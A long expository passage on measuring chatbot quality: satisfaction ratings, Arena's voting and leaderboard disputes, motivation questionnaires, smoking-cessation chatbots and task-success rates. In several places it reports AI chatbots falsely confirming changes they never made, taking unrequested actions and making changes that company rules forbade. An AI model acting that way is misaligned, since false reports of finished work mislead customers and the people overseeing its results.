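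An airline could test this by randomly assigning customers to rate the chatbot either inside the chat or on a separate page immediately afterwards. Comparing chat ratings with an emailed survey would not be enough, because customers who answer later may have discovered that the booking never changed.

### The Alexa Prize ratings

The Alexa Prize was an early large-scale trial of single-question ratings. In this Amazon competition, university teams built chatbots for social conversation and Amazon's customers talked to them. At the end of a conversation, customers had to rate from one to five how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again. The question is about motivation to return, though researchers have treated the answers as a general measure of user experience. The review *Quality Assessment Methods for Textual Conversational Interfaces* lists intention to use a chatbot separately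 from satisfaction with it.

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the chatbot that won the Alexa Prize in 2018. Users gave 44.0% of the conversations the top rating and 10.7% the lowest, and the average rating was 3.74. The researchers kept only conversations of ten turns, so the sample leaves out users who gave up sooner.

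They then showed an expert 50 conversations that customers had rated five, and the expert rated 27 of them four or less. In a second test, two researchers read about 400 pairs of conversations and chose the one that would make them more likely to come back if they were the user. The two usually agreed with each other, but their choice conflicted with the customers' ratings in about a third of the pairs. The conflict rate was 16% when the ratings were four points apart, but rose to 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they were one point apart.

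Liang and colleagues conclude that the customers' ratings are extremely noisy, and customers do differ in how generous they are. But the disagreement may also arise because the experts were judging someone else's experience from a transcript. A customer who loves the film being discussed may want to come back after a conversation that an expert finds clumsy. Either way, a developer shouldn't conclude that one conversation went worse than another just because it got four stars instead of five. Averages over thousands of conversations are safer.

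### Rating one conversation or choosing between two

Comparisons can get around differences in how generously people rate. Someone who gives everything five stars can still say which of two conversations was better. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested whether comparisons also make differences between chatbots easier to detect.

Paid crowd workers talked to versions of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, in conversations with six messages from each side. Some workers chose between two replies after each of their messages. Some marked each reply from one chatbot and then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Others read two complete conversations and chose the speaker they would prefer to talk to. The researchers expected the full version of BlenderBot to beat three weaker ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the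 full version won when workers were asked about preference. For the two methods that rate one chatbot at a time, the researchers drew ratings at random and counted how often the full version had the higher rating.

| Opponent of the full version | Choice between replies | Choice between conversations | Marks for each reply | Rating of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
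| Much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Model without training on conversations | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best throughout. Comparisons detected the difference in reply length far better, probably because a long answer stands out beside a short one. This could be a drawback, since a user who sees only the short answer may be happy with it. Choosing between replies worked best against the model without conversational training, whose replies often made little sense in context, but it failed to distinguish the full version from the much smaller model.

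Some of the gaps in the table also come from how the researchers counted the results. For choices between replies, they dropped the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won more of the remaining turns. Counting each remaining turn separately would have given 82% instead of 93%.

The experiment also showed why an average of thumbs differs from a rating of the whole conversation. Workers' final ratings were more closely related to their marks for later replies than to their marks for earlier ones, so an apology at the end could improve the final rating without changing the marks for earlier replies. Ratings of single chatbots also varied a lot from day to day, perhaps because different workers were available, so the researchers collected these ratings for all four chatbots at the same time.

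Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, reached a less favourable result for comparisons. Trained outside raters judged 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. The researchers tested each method on all six pairs of chatbots, using 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 comparisons per pair. On overall quality, rating every reply showed a statistically significant difference for four pairs, while rating whole conversations and comparing them each showed one for a single pair.

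In their own method, ABC-Eval, raters mark whether each reply shows a specific behaviour, such as contradicting an earlier statement. Labels for false facts distinguished the chatbots in all six pairs, and labels for self-contradiction did so in five. But the final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for eight ratings of the whole conversation.

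But a measure that separates chatbots well may be only weakly related to satisfaction. How well a chatbot handled facts poorly predicted how the students rated their conversations. Irrelevant replies and failures of common sense or empathy predicted the ratings better. Finch and colleagues still considered ratings of whole conversations perhaps the most cost-effective measure of overall quality, and recommended adding the labels to find specific weaknesses.

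These experiments tested an earlier generation of chatbots. The four that Finch and colleagues studied violated common sense in about 15–20% of their replies, and raters may find it harder to choose between two chatbots that are both fluent and sensible. Later research has relied on much larger collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any request and sees replies from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons: the first is better, the second is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to follow the same marking scheme. Each visitor therefore decides what "better" means, which may be accuracy for one person and tone for another.

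Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model one score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other. On Arena's scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

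Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. A program finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

The formula also predicts results for models that users haven't compared directly. If A beats B in three votes out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C in two votes out of three, the odds are 2 to 1. The odds multiply, so A should beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 500 points to every model's score wouldn't change the predictions. A score of 1,200 therefore shows only that users preferred the model to others with lower scores, not that they were satisfied with it.

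In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) checked the formula against 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it underestimates differences between closely related models. The larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller one, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because related models give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few points where they differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, but it matters more to a developer who wants to know how often users will prefer a new version to the old one. Direct votes between the two versions would be a better guide.

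### Disputes over public arenas

The most detailed criticism of Arena comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

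Private testing can raise a score in two ways. First, even identical models get slightly different scores by chance, because different voters judge them on different requests, so the best of 27 scores is likely to be too high. Second, the developer can choose a version that Arena's voters really do prefer, whether or not it is more useful elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. They also entered two identical copies of a model on the real site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

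Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary, and that the scores of the two copies were within the margin of error. It calculated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. Eleven points would raise the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

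Arena's answer on luck is convincing, but new votes don't remove the second advantage. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Judging by the published margins, luck alone would not often produce a 38-point gap. Arena regards this kind of selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is true if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's eventual users. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to enter dozens of versions and hide the low scores.

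The version of a model on the leaderboard can differ from the one released to the public. For Llama 4, Meta entered a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also said it would add the public version to the leaderboard and change its own policies.

Developers can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9% by making Arena data 70% of its training mixture. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much human voters would have preferred the trained model. The experiment still suggests that a model can learn the style or subject matter of this kind of test.

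Another objection is that voters reward answers that look good. According to research summarised in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), preference votes favour apparent helpfulness and do little to enforce factual accuracy, honesty or safety. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Random voting would produce about the same rate of disagreement if all the votes were choices between two answers.

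That result is hard to reconcile with the test by Chiang and colleagues, in which ordinary voters and experts agreed 72–83% of the time. Surge AI may have examined harder cases or applied a stricter standard of accuracy, and it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable. Still, an ordinary voter cannot easily notice a made-up claim that sounds plausible, just as the airline customer cannot see the database.

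Arena has begun to measure some of this separately. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, it has added a leaderboard that tracks whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. The airline's chatbot did the last of these. The same report put Arena's value at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Arena now earns money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers whose models it ranks.

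### Rising standards

Only the "both are bad" button resembles a satisfaction rating, because it lets voters judge whether the answers are good enough and not just which is better. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it to test whether people's standards change. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

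For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The order of preference was much steadier. In 2024, the year with most of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the result. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, but removing them barely changed the trend.

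Growing expectations are a good explanation for the rise, and they fit the ISO definition, under which satisfaction depends on what the user expected. People may also have started asking harder questions, but the rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests, and it also appeared for easy requests in English. The public data contain only labels for the requests, not their text, so the researchers could have missed some change in what people asked.

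Over the same period the models on the site improved greatly. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so that figure alone does not show the improvement.

A company faces the same ambiguity when its star ratings stay flat for a year or fall after an update. It can keep an old version of the chatbot running unchanged for a small random group of users and collect ratings for both versions at the same time. If ratings of the old version fall too, the users or their requests have probably changed. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on Arena's data. They estimated the monthly drift for each model from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage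 points a month.

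## Measuring motivation

Chatbot studies measure motivation to use the chatbot, do the task at hand, learn a subject or change a habit, and the same questionnaire item can measure any of these. For example, a pupil who has just practised fractions with a tutoring chatbot might agree that they "would be willing to do this again" because they find it valuable, but "this" could mean using the chatbot or practising fractions.

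| What the pupil takes "this" to mean | What agreement suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the chatbot | The pupil would use it again | Whether the pupil would do fractions without it |
| Doing these exercises | The pupil would do more of them | Whether the pupil wants to learn other mathematics |
| Learning mathematics | The pupil values the subject | Whether the chatbot had anything to do with it |
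| Studying every evening | The pupil wants to keep up the habit | Whether the pupil will |

Research on "AI and motivation" covers motivation to do different things. *From Adoption to Continuance* examines university English teachers' motivation to keep using generative AI, while *Analyzing the network structure of students’ motivation to learn AI* is about motivation to learn how AI works. *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity* examines motivation to read. One pupil in that study looked forward to the weekly sessions with the chatbot Doubao, and another had bought a science book. Buying the book is better evidence of motivation to read, because the first pupil may just have liked Doubao.

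The labels vary even more than the objects. A 2025 scoping review by Huang and colleagues counted 32 motivational variables in 43 studies.

### Self-determination theory

The main questionnaires are based on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed to explain human motivation. Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff (2024) describe it in *Designing for Sustained Motivation*, a review of technologies that help people change their behaviour. The theory distinguishes intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, from extrinsic motivation, which is doing it for a separate result.

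Self-determination theory divides extrinsic motivation into four kinds, according to how far the person has made the reason their own. A smoker who quits to win a bonus from an employer shows external regulation. One who quits to stop feeling guilty shows introjected regulation, because they still feel pressure but it comes from themselves. One who quits because good health matters to them shows identified regulation. If not smoking has also become part of how they see themselves and fits their other values, they show integrated regulation. Someone with no intention of acting is "amotivated".

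According to the theory, motivation lasts longer when people feel that their reason for acting is their own, and they come to feel this more easily when three needs are met: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (feeling able to do the task) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). A reward may stop motivating people once it ends.

Hardly anyone enjoys giving up cigarettes, so a chatbot for smokers has little intrinsic motivation to build on and has to help them find their own reasons to quit. A questionnaire about enjoyment would mostly measure whether the smokers liked the chat rather than their motivation to quit.

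A single total score also doesn't show what kind of motivation a student has. Two students can be equally keen to study AI, one out of curiosity and the other out of shame at falling behind. In a survey of 1,465 students at 47 universities, *Analyzing the network structure of students’ motivation to learn AI* identified introjected regulation, which is motivation by guilt or shame, as central and concluded that many students learned about AI mainly for that reason. The method doesn't support that conclusion, because a central variable in a network analysis is one with strong links to the others, and it need not be common.

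### The two inventories

The Intrinsic Motivation Inventory grew out of laboratory experiments by Ryan and colleagues in the early 1980s. People fill it in after an activity, rating each statement from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true"). It has seven subscales:

| Subscale | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Interest and enjoyment | "I enjoyed doing this activity very much" |
| Perceived competence | "I think I am pretty good at this activity" |
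| Effort and importance | "I put a lot of effort into this" |
| Pressure and tension | "I felt very tense while doing this activity" |
| Perceived choice | "I did this activity because I wanted to" |
| Value and usefulness | "I believe this activity could be of some value to me" |
| Relatedness | "I feel close to this person" |

Only the interest/enjoyment subscale of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory measures intrinsic motivation directly. Perceived choice and competence should encourage intrinsic motivation, and pressure should undermine it. The value/usefulness subscale measures how far people have internalised a reason for doing an activity, which belongs with extrinsic motivation because people can find an activity useful without enjoying it.

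To score a subscale, researchers subtract the answers to unfavourable statements from 8 and average all the answers. If a user gives 6 to "very interesting", 2 to "did not hold my attention at all" and 5 to a statement about enjoyment, the 2 becomes a 6 and the score is (6 + 6 + 5) / 3, or about 5.7. Each subscale gets its own score. Adding them up would make little sense, since a high score is good for enjoyment but bad for pressure.

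Researchers usually pick the subscales that suit their study and replace "this activity" with something more specific.

The User Motivation Inventory, which Brühlmann and colleagues published in 2018, measures why people use a technology. It has three statements for each of six kinds of motivation: the four extrinsic kinds, intrinsic motivation and amotivation. It can distinguish a customer who likes an airline's chatbot from one who uses it because the airline has closed its phone line, even if both use it equally often.

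Neither inventory is designed to measure people's reasons for changing a habit. *Validation of the French Smoking Cessation Motivation Scale with French Smokers* (Bustamante and Romo, 2022) tested a scale that is, on 13,044 people who had started a programme in a smoking app. The scale is also based on self-determination theory and had an alpha of 0.86. A chatbot developer could use a scale like this alongside the User Motivation Inventory to find out whether users had become more motivated to quit or only to use the chatbot.

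### A few items, or one merged score

Azzini, Baroni and Celino (2025) heavily adapted the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory in *A Conversational Approach to Well-being Awareness Creation and Behavioural Intention*. They recruited 600 people online to talk to Allegra, a scripted chatbot that acts as a well-being counsellor. The conversation took just under three minutes on average. Participants then rated twelve statements, three each for interest, value, trust and relatedness.

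The twelve statements had an alpha of 0.95, and all loaded on one factor in an exploratory factor analysis. Azzini and colleagues therefore merged the four subscales into a single intrinsic motivation score.

The alpha doesn't justify this. With twelve items, 0.95 implies an average correlation of about 0.61, and four distinct groups of statements could produce the same figure. If items correlated at 0.80 within each group and 0.57 across groups, alpha would still be 0.95. The factor analysis is a better reason, but it could only sort the statements that people had answered, and these overlap a good deal:

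- Willingness to chat with Allegra again because it "has some value to me" counts towards value, and "I'd like a chance to interact with Allegra again" counts towards relatedness.
- "I think that chatting with Allegra is an important activity" counts towards trust, though it says nothing about trust and closely resembles a statement about value.
- The original inventory has no trust subscale. It puts statements about trusting the other person under relatedness.

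The analysis may have failed to separate the four qualities because the questionnaire had already mixed them, so the result is weak evidence that users see interest and trust as the same thing.

The merged score also hides a difference between interest, which averaged 4.71 out of 7, and relatedness, which averaged 4.07. The paper reports that a t-test found no significant difference between the subscales, but with 600 respondents and the published spreads, this gap is at least eight times its standard error. A designer would want to know that people found Allegra interesting but felt less close to it, since making a chatbot friendlier and improving its content are different tasks.

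One of the published correlations is wrong or comes from a different calculation. Each of the four subscales correlated with the intention to change behaviour at between 0.54 and 0.58, but the merged score correlated at only 0.42. An average of four scores can't correlate more weakly with that intention than every one of the four scores does.

Azzini and colleagues define behavioural intention as the perceived likelihood of using the chatbot in future, but the statements used to measure it are about following Allegra's suggestion and changing daily activities. Someone who resolved to take a brisk walk twice a week but did not expect to use Allegra again would score high on these statements, even though their behavioural intention, as defined, would be low.

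The average intention was 5.79 out of 7, which the researchers take as a sign that the conversation worked. But nobody measured intention beforehand, and people who sign up to discuss a healthy lifestyle may already have had good intentions. The study also cannot show that motivation caused the greater awareness that users reported. Users answered all the statements in one sitting, and their answers on motivation and awareness were so closely related (0.93 in the final model) that they barely distinguished between the two.

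In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) used only six statements from the inventory but kept the subscales separate. Their 300 participants each chose a goal of walking more, eating better or spending less time on screens. A fifth received a ready-made app. For the rest, a language model wrote an app on the spot, and some could ask for up to three revisions in ordinary language. For some, the model also used what they had written about their interests.

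The three statements on value had an alpha of 0.92, but the three on perceived choice reached only 0.58. One of these was about having some choice over the activity, and another was about doing it because one wanted to. The third, which was reverse-scored, was "I felt like I had to do this". The participants were paid volunteers, who may have felt free to join the study but obliged to finish it to get the money. Their answers would then be sensible but inconsistent with one another.

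It is also unclear what the "activity" was. The paper's methods describe it as creating, reviewing and selecting the app, but participants read in the questionnaire that it meant interacting with the app and reviewing it. A person who had asked for three revisions could answer differently depending on the definition, and the people with the ready-made app had not created anything.

Low reliability makes real differences harder to find. Measured in standard deviations, a true difference shrinks to its original size times the square root of the scale's reliability. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability here, a true difference of 0.47 would appear as 0.36. This was the observed difference in perceived choice between people whose app drew on their interests and people whose app did not. It was no longer significant after correction for testing many outcomes, but a study with 60 people per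 group could easily miss an effect of this size. With more statements about choice, the researchers would have had a better chance of finding out whether the difference was real.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the six statements as a measure of intrinsic motivation, but the statements measure whether people felt free and whether they thought the activity useful. None of them covers interest or enjoyment.

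### Novelty

Allegra's users answered their questionnaire within minutes of first using the chatbot, when interest in it is hard to distinguish from interest in something new. Some of the teachers in *From Adoption to Continuance* said they tried generative AI because it was new, and one explained, "I like to try new things".

Fryer and colleagues (2017), in *Stimulating and sustaining interest in a language course*, tested whether students stay interested in working with a chatbot. Over 12 weeks, 122 students each did speaking tasks in a foreign language with both a chatbot and a human partner. Their interest in the chatbot tasks dropped after the first one, but their interest in the tasks with a human did not. Because every student worked with both, general weariness with the course can't explain the difference. Chatbots were worse at conversation then, and a current one might hold students'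 interest for longer. Still, a single measurement in the first week would have overstated how well the chatbot motivated students over the course.

Asking people about their motivation repeatedly can reveal a dip that surveys at only the beginning and end would miss. In a study by Liu and Reinders, a chatbot asked 24 students one question about their motivation every week for 15 weeks. One question a week is little enough work for people to keep answering.

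The cause of a trend in motivation is hard to identify because this study had no control group without the chatbot. Over 15 weeks, students get better at a subject, make friends in class and start to worry about exams, any of which can raise or lower motivation. Students may also answer more politely because the chatbot itself asks the question. The simplest improvement would be to give half the students the chatbot from the start and the other half after seven weeks, and to measure everyone's motivation with a neutral weekly form. If each group's motivation rose when it got the chatbot and fell again a few weeks later, novelty would be the likely explanation.

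Long studies also lose participants, and the bored ones leave first. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, of whom 60 rate their motivation at 3 out of 7 and 40 rate it at 6. The average is 4.2. Three months later, 45 of the less motivated users have left, and everyone who remains rates their motivation half a point lower than before. The average is now about 4.7, even though nobody's motivation has risen. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a real increase by comparing the remaining users only with their own earlier answers, and by reporting how many people left.

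Alberts and colleagues cite a study in which people uninstalled about 53% of health apps within 30 days. In surveys, users often give boredom and loss of motivation as their reasons.

### Readiness to quit smoking

Researchers can test motivation scores more strictly in smoking studies, where they can check whether people quit. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIBot, a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4o. MIBot practises motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor gives little advice and helps clients find their own reasons to change.

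The researchers tested the chatbot on 106 smokers, who answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 10: how important quitting was to them, how confident they were that they would succeed if they started now, and how ready they were to start. Clinicians call these questions rulers. The smokers answered them before the conversation, straight after it and a week later.

| Ruler | Before | Just after | One week later | Change over the week |
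|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 |

The changes in importance and confidence were statistically significant, but the change in readiness was not. Confidence rose in around 60% of participants and stayed the same in 28%. The gain was still there after a week, which is encouraging because the pleasant effect of a good conversation might have faded by then.

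There was no control group, and part of the rise in confidence would probably have happened anyway. Ali and colleagues started with 159 people and kept mainly those who rated their confidence at 5 or below. Answers vary from day to day, so people picked for low answers tend to give higher ones the next time, an effect known as regression to the mean. The expected rise is

(1 − r) × (average of everyone − average of those selected)

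where r is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. If the 53 people left out had an average confidence of 8, the average of the whole group was about 4.5. With an r of 0.7, the selected smokers would then have gained about half a point without any chatbot. That would account for less than a third of the observed gain. The participants were also paid, as the researchers acknowledge, and may have given the answers they thought were wanted.

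Ali and colleagues also measured motivation from what the smokers said. A language model labelled their statements as "change talk", such as wanting to quit, "sustain talk", such as saying that smoking helps them relax, or neutral. Change talk made up 59% of the non-neutral statements. The figure was 53% in transcripts of good human counselling and 23% in transcripts of poor counselling. This measure doesn't need a questionnaire, but the counsellor's questions can affect the result. A chatbot that keeps asking what would be good about quitting will elicit more change talk, even from people who have no plans to quit. The human transcripts were also demonstrations from the internet, and many were about habits other than smoking.

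Whether any of this leads to quitting depends on whether the rulers predict it. In *Motivation rulers for smoking cessation*, Boudreaux, Sullivan and colleagues (2012) put similar questions to 375 smokers in ten American emergency departments and phoned them two weeks later. By then 121 had tried to quit, and 24 of them had not smoked for at least a week. The researchers counted the 131 people they couldn't reach as still smoking, but handling the missing data another way gave similar results.

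Smokers with higher ruler scores were more likely to have tried to quit. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 1.21 times the odds of a week's abstinence rather than continued smoking. But among those who had tried, only nicotine dependence distinguished those who succeeded from those who relapsed once the other measures were taken into account; the ruler scores did not. With just 24 successes, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but a systematic review cited in *Self-perceived ability to cope with stress and depressive mood without smoking* supports the same conclusion, that motivation mostly predicts who tries to quit and dependence predicts who succeeds.

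Confidence may be an exception. *Durability of Abstinence After Completing a Comprehensive Digital Smoking Cessation Program* found that more confident participants were more likely to have stayed off cigarettes about seven months after they enrolled. At an Italian clinic described in *Self-efficacy in predicting smoking cessation*, almost 60% of the highly confident smokers had failed to quit after a year, while more than 20% of the least confident had succeeded. So confidence helps predict a group's success rate, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular smoker will quit.

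If raising a smoker's confidence worked as well as having been confident all along, MIBot's 1.7-point gain would multiply the odds of a week's abstinence by about 1.4 (1.21 to the power of 1.7). That is doubtful because confident smokers may differ in other ways, for example in having quit before, which a chatbot can't change. The questions also differ. Boudreaux and colleagues asked how confident people were that they *would* quit within the next month, so a smoker with no plans to quit would give a low answer. MIBot's question was whether they would succeed *if* they started now, and a smoker can be sure of that without intending to start. Readiness, the ruler closest to that intention, hardly changed.

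The follow-up survey also asked whether people had tried to quit during the week. The paper's results section omits the answers, but they are in the researchers' released dataset. Readers would learn more about MIBot from them than from a further one-point gain on a motivation ruler.

Some researchers measure quitting itself. *Data Augmentation Supporting a Conversational Agent Designed for Smoking Cessation Support Groups* (2025) summarises a trial of another chatbot, QuitBot, in which 63% of those who completed the programme had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 38.5% of a control group that used a text-message service. Quitting is the right outcome to measure, but the 63% figure covers only people who finished. Smokers who relapse are likely to stop using the chatbot too, so leaving them out makes the success rate look higher.

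### Time spent, return visits and intention to use

Companies log how long people chat and how often they come back, so they can easily treat this engagement as a measure of motivation. The logs show what people did, which no questionnaire can, but people's reasons are much less clear.

In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, people with the ready-made app took a median of 8.4 minutes to complete the study, while those who got an app based on their interests, and could revise it, took 32.4 minutes. The study did not detect that the second group was more satisfied or more determined to reach their goal. Much of the extra time was spent waiting, because the model typically needed more than three minutes to write an app and rewrote the whole app at each revision. Using total time to measure engagement would have included this waiting.

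Counting users' actions can also mislead. Among the people who could revise their app, average satisfaction was 5.00 out of 7 for those who asked for one revision, 4.81 for those who asked for two and 3.72 for those who asked for three. People whose first app suited them badly probably kept trying to fix it, so a company that counted revisions would see them as its most enthusiastic users.

Return visits are just as ambiguous. The airline customer whose booking is still for Friday will have to come back to the chatbot, while a smoker who has quit for good may never need to. People also return because an app keeps sending them reminders. Alberts and colleagues cite a survey of behaviour-change apps in which reminders were the most common motivational feature, perhaps because they bring users back.

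Questions about intention to use avoid some of these problems, since people can say that they would return gladly or only if they had to. But intending to use a chatbot is different from intending to do what it is for. Ahmed and colleagues measured both. With each additional revision, people rated themselves about a third of a point less likely to use the app in everyday life, while their intention to work towards their goal, such as eating better, stayed the same. That intention averaged 5.89 out of 7 across the whole study, so it had little room to vary.

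Ahmed and colleagues describe a study of Bloom, an app in which a language model coaches people to exercise. Bloom affected several psychological and engagement measures but not how physically active people were.

Alberts and colleagues found the same confusion in design research. They reviewed 15 papers that applied self-determination theory to technologies for changing behaviour, and concluded that designers often used the theory to make the technology engaging instead of helping people value the new behaviour for their own reasons. If users exercise only because they enjoy the app, they may stop when they get bored with it or when the company shuts it down. Researchers could test this directly by taking the chatbot away and seeing whether people carry on with the behaviour. Usage logs can't show this, because they end when people stop using the chatbot.

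## Measuring task achievement

Companies and researchers use at least five methods to decide whether a user achieved a task, and these methods can give different results for the same conversation. Task achievement still looks easier to measure than satisfaction or motivation, because a goal such as moving a booking leaves a record that somebody can check.

| Method | What counts as success | What it can miss |
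|---|---|---|
| Preset answer | The user ends up with an answer that experts wrote down beforehand | Good answers that the experts didn't think of |
| Database record | The booking is now for Sunday | Whether the customer agreed to the fee or knows about the change |
| Expert judgement | A trained reader thinks the chatbot met the request | Anything outside the transcript |
| User's report | The customer says the chatbot met the request | Mistakes the customer hasn't noticed |
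| No handover | The conversation ends without a member of staff | Customers who gave up |

Many studies don't measure task achievement. Abd-Alrazaq, Safi and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Metrics Used to Evaluate Health Care Chatbots*, reviewed 65 evaluations and found only three that calculated the task completion rate from conversation logs. Thirty-seven measured usability, nearly always with a questionnaire.

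Users' reports of success can be almost unrelated to whether the final database is correct. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and then say whether the chatbot had succeeded. People reported full success in 67% of conversations where the final database was right and 70.6% of those where it was wrong.

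Part of the reason is that customers can't see the database. The participants were also following written instructions, and someone who forgot half of them could get everything they asked for and still fail the database check. Some of the tasks also had errors. When the company's rules forbade a request, the right result was a polite refusal, which a participant could reasonably report as a failure.

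A language model can judge transcripts more cheaply than an expert, and companies can use one on live conversations, which have no prepared correct result to check against. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such a judge on simulated conversations. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database check only 56.2% of the time. It was therefore very reliable but not a valid measure of success. In eleven conversations, the chatbot made a change that the company's rules forbade. The judge approved at least ten of them, even when given the rules, and a stronger model approved six.

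A simple program caught all eleven by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did. However, someone has to work out in advance whether a change should happen, and the program would presumably accept a booking that the chatbot had moved to the wrong day.

### One hundred conversations, three success rates

Suppose 100 customers ask the airline's chatbot to move a booking. At the end, every customer reports whether the chatbot solved the problem. A week later, the airline checks which bookings the chatbot really moved.

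| What happened | Conversations | Kept away from staff | User says solved | Solved a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot moved the booking and the customer could tell | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| The chatbot moved the booking but the customer wasn't sure | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The chatbot confirmed a change it never made | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| The customer gave up | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| The customer asked for a member of staff | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
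| **Success rate** | **100** | **80%** | **60%** | **45%** |

The first rate, 80%, is called containment. It measures how much work the chatbot kept away from the airline's staff, which matters for costs, but it includes 35 customers who didn't get what they wanted. The other two are resolution rates, one based on users' reports and the other on the record. An airline could advertise the same chatbot as having a "success rate" of 80% or 45%.

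The 45% leaves out customers who got the right flight through staff. If staff solved all 20 of the requests they took over, 65 customers had the right flight after a week. If the airline hid the button for reaching staff and ten of those 20 customers gave up, containment would rise to 90%, but the number of customers with the right flight would fall to 55.

Waiting a week exposes the 18 false confirmations, but by then a customer who spotted the mistake may have phoned the airline to fix it. The booking will then be for Sunday although the chatbot failed, so the airline needs to know who made the change. Counting a request as resolved when the customer doesn't come back is easier, but it has the same problem as containment, because people who have given up don't come back either.

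### Partial success, changing goals and conversations without a task

A customer might ask the chatbot to move a flight, add a bag and send a receipt. If it does only the first two, an all-or-nothing measure gives it 0% and a measure of the share completed gives it 67%. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) examined 36 conversations in which a shop's chatbot had failed. In 19% of them, the chatbot had dealt with only part of a longer request.

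A model's average score can be much higher than the share of tasks it fully completes. According to EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%*, most leading models averaged about 85% to 91% on sales tasks in a test by the software vendor Rox, but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. For example, if a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time.

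*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) uses a strict score, under which a chatbot must pass every check set for a task. The checks can cover its actions, their order, its reply, and which records it should have changed or left alone. Sixteen systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks.

Which score is better depends on whether the finished parts are useful by themselves. A customer who has the right flight but no receipt has most of what they wanted, but one whose outbound flight has moved and whose return flight hasn't may be worse off than before, and a score of 50% would then be too high.

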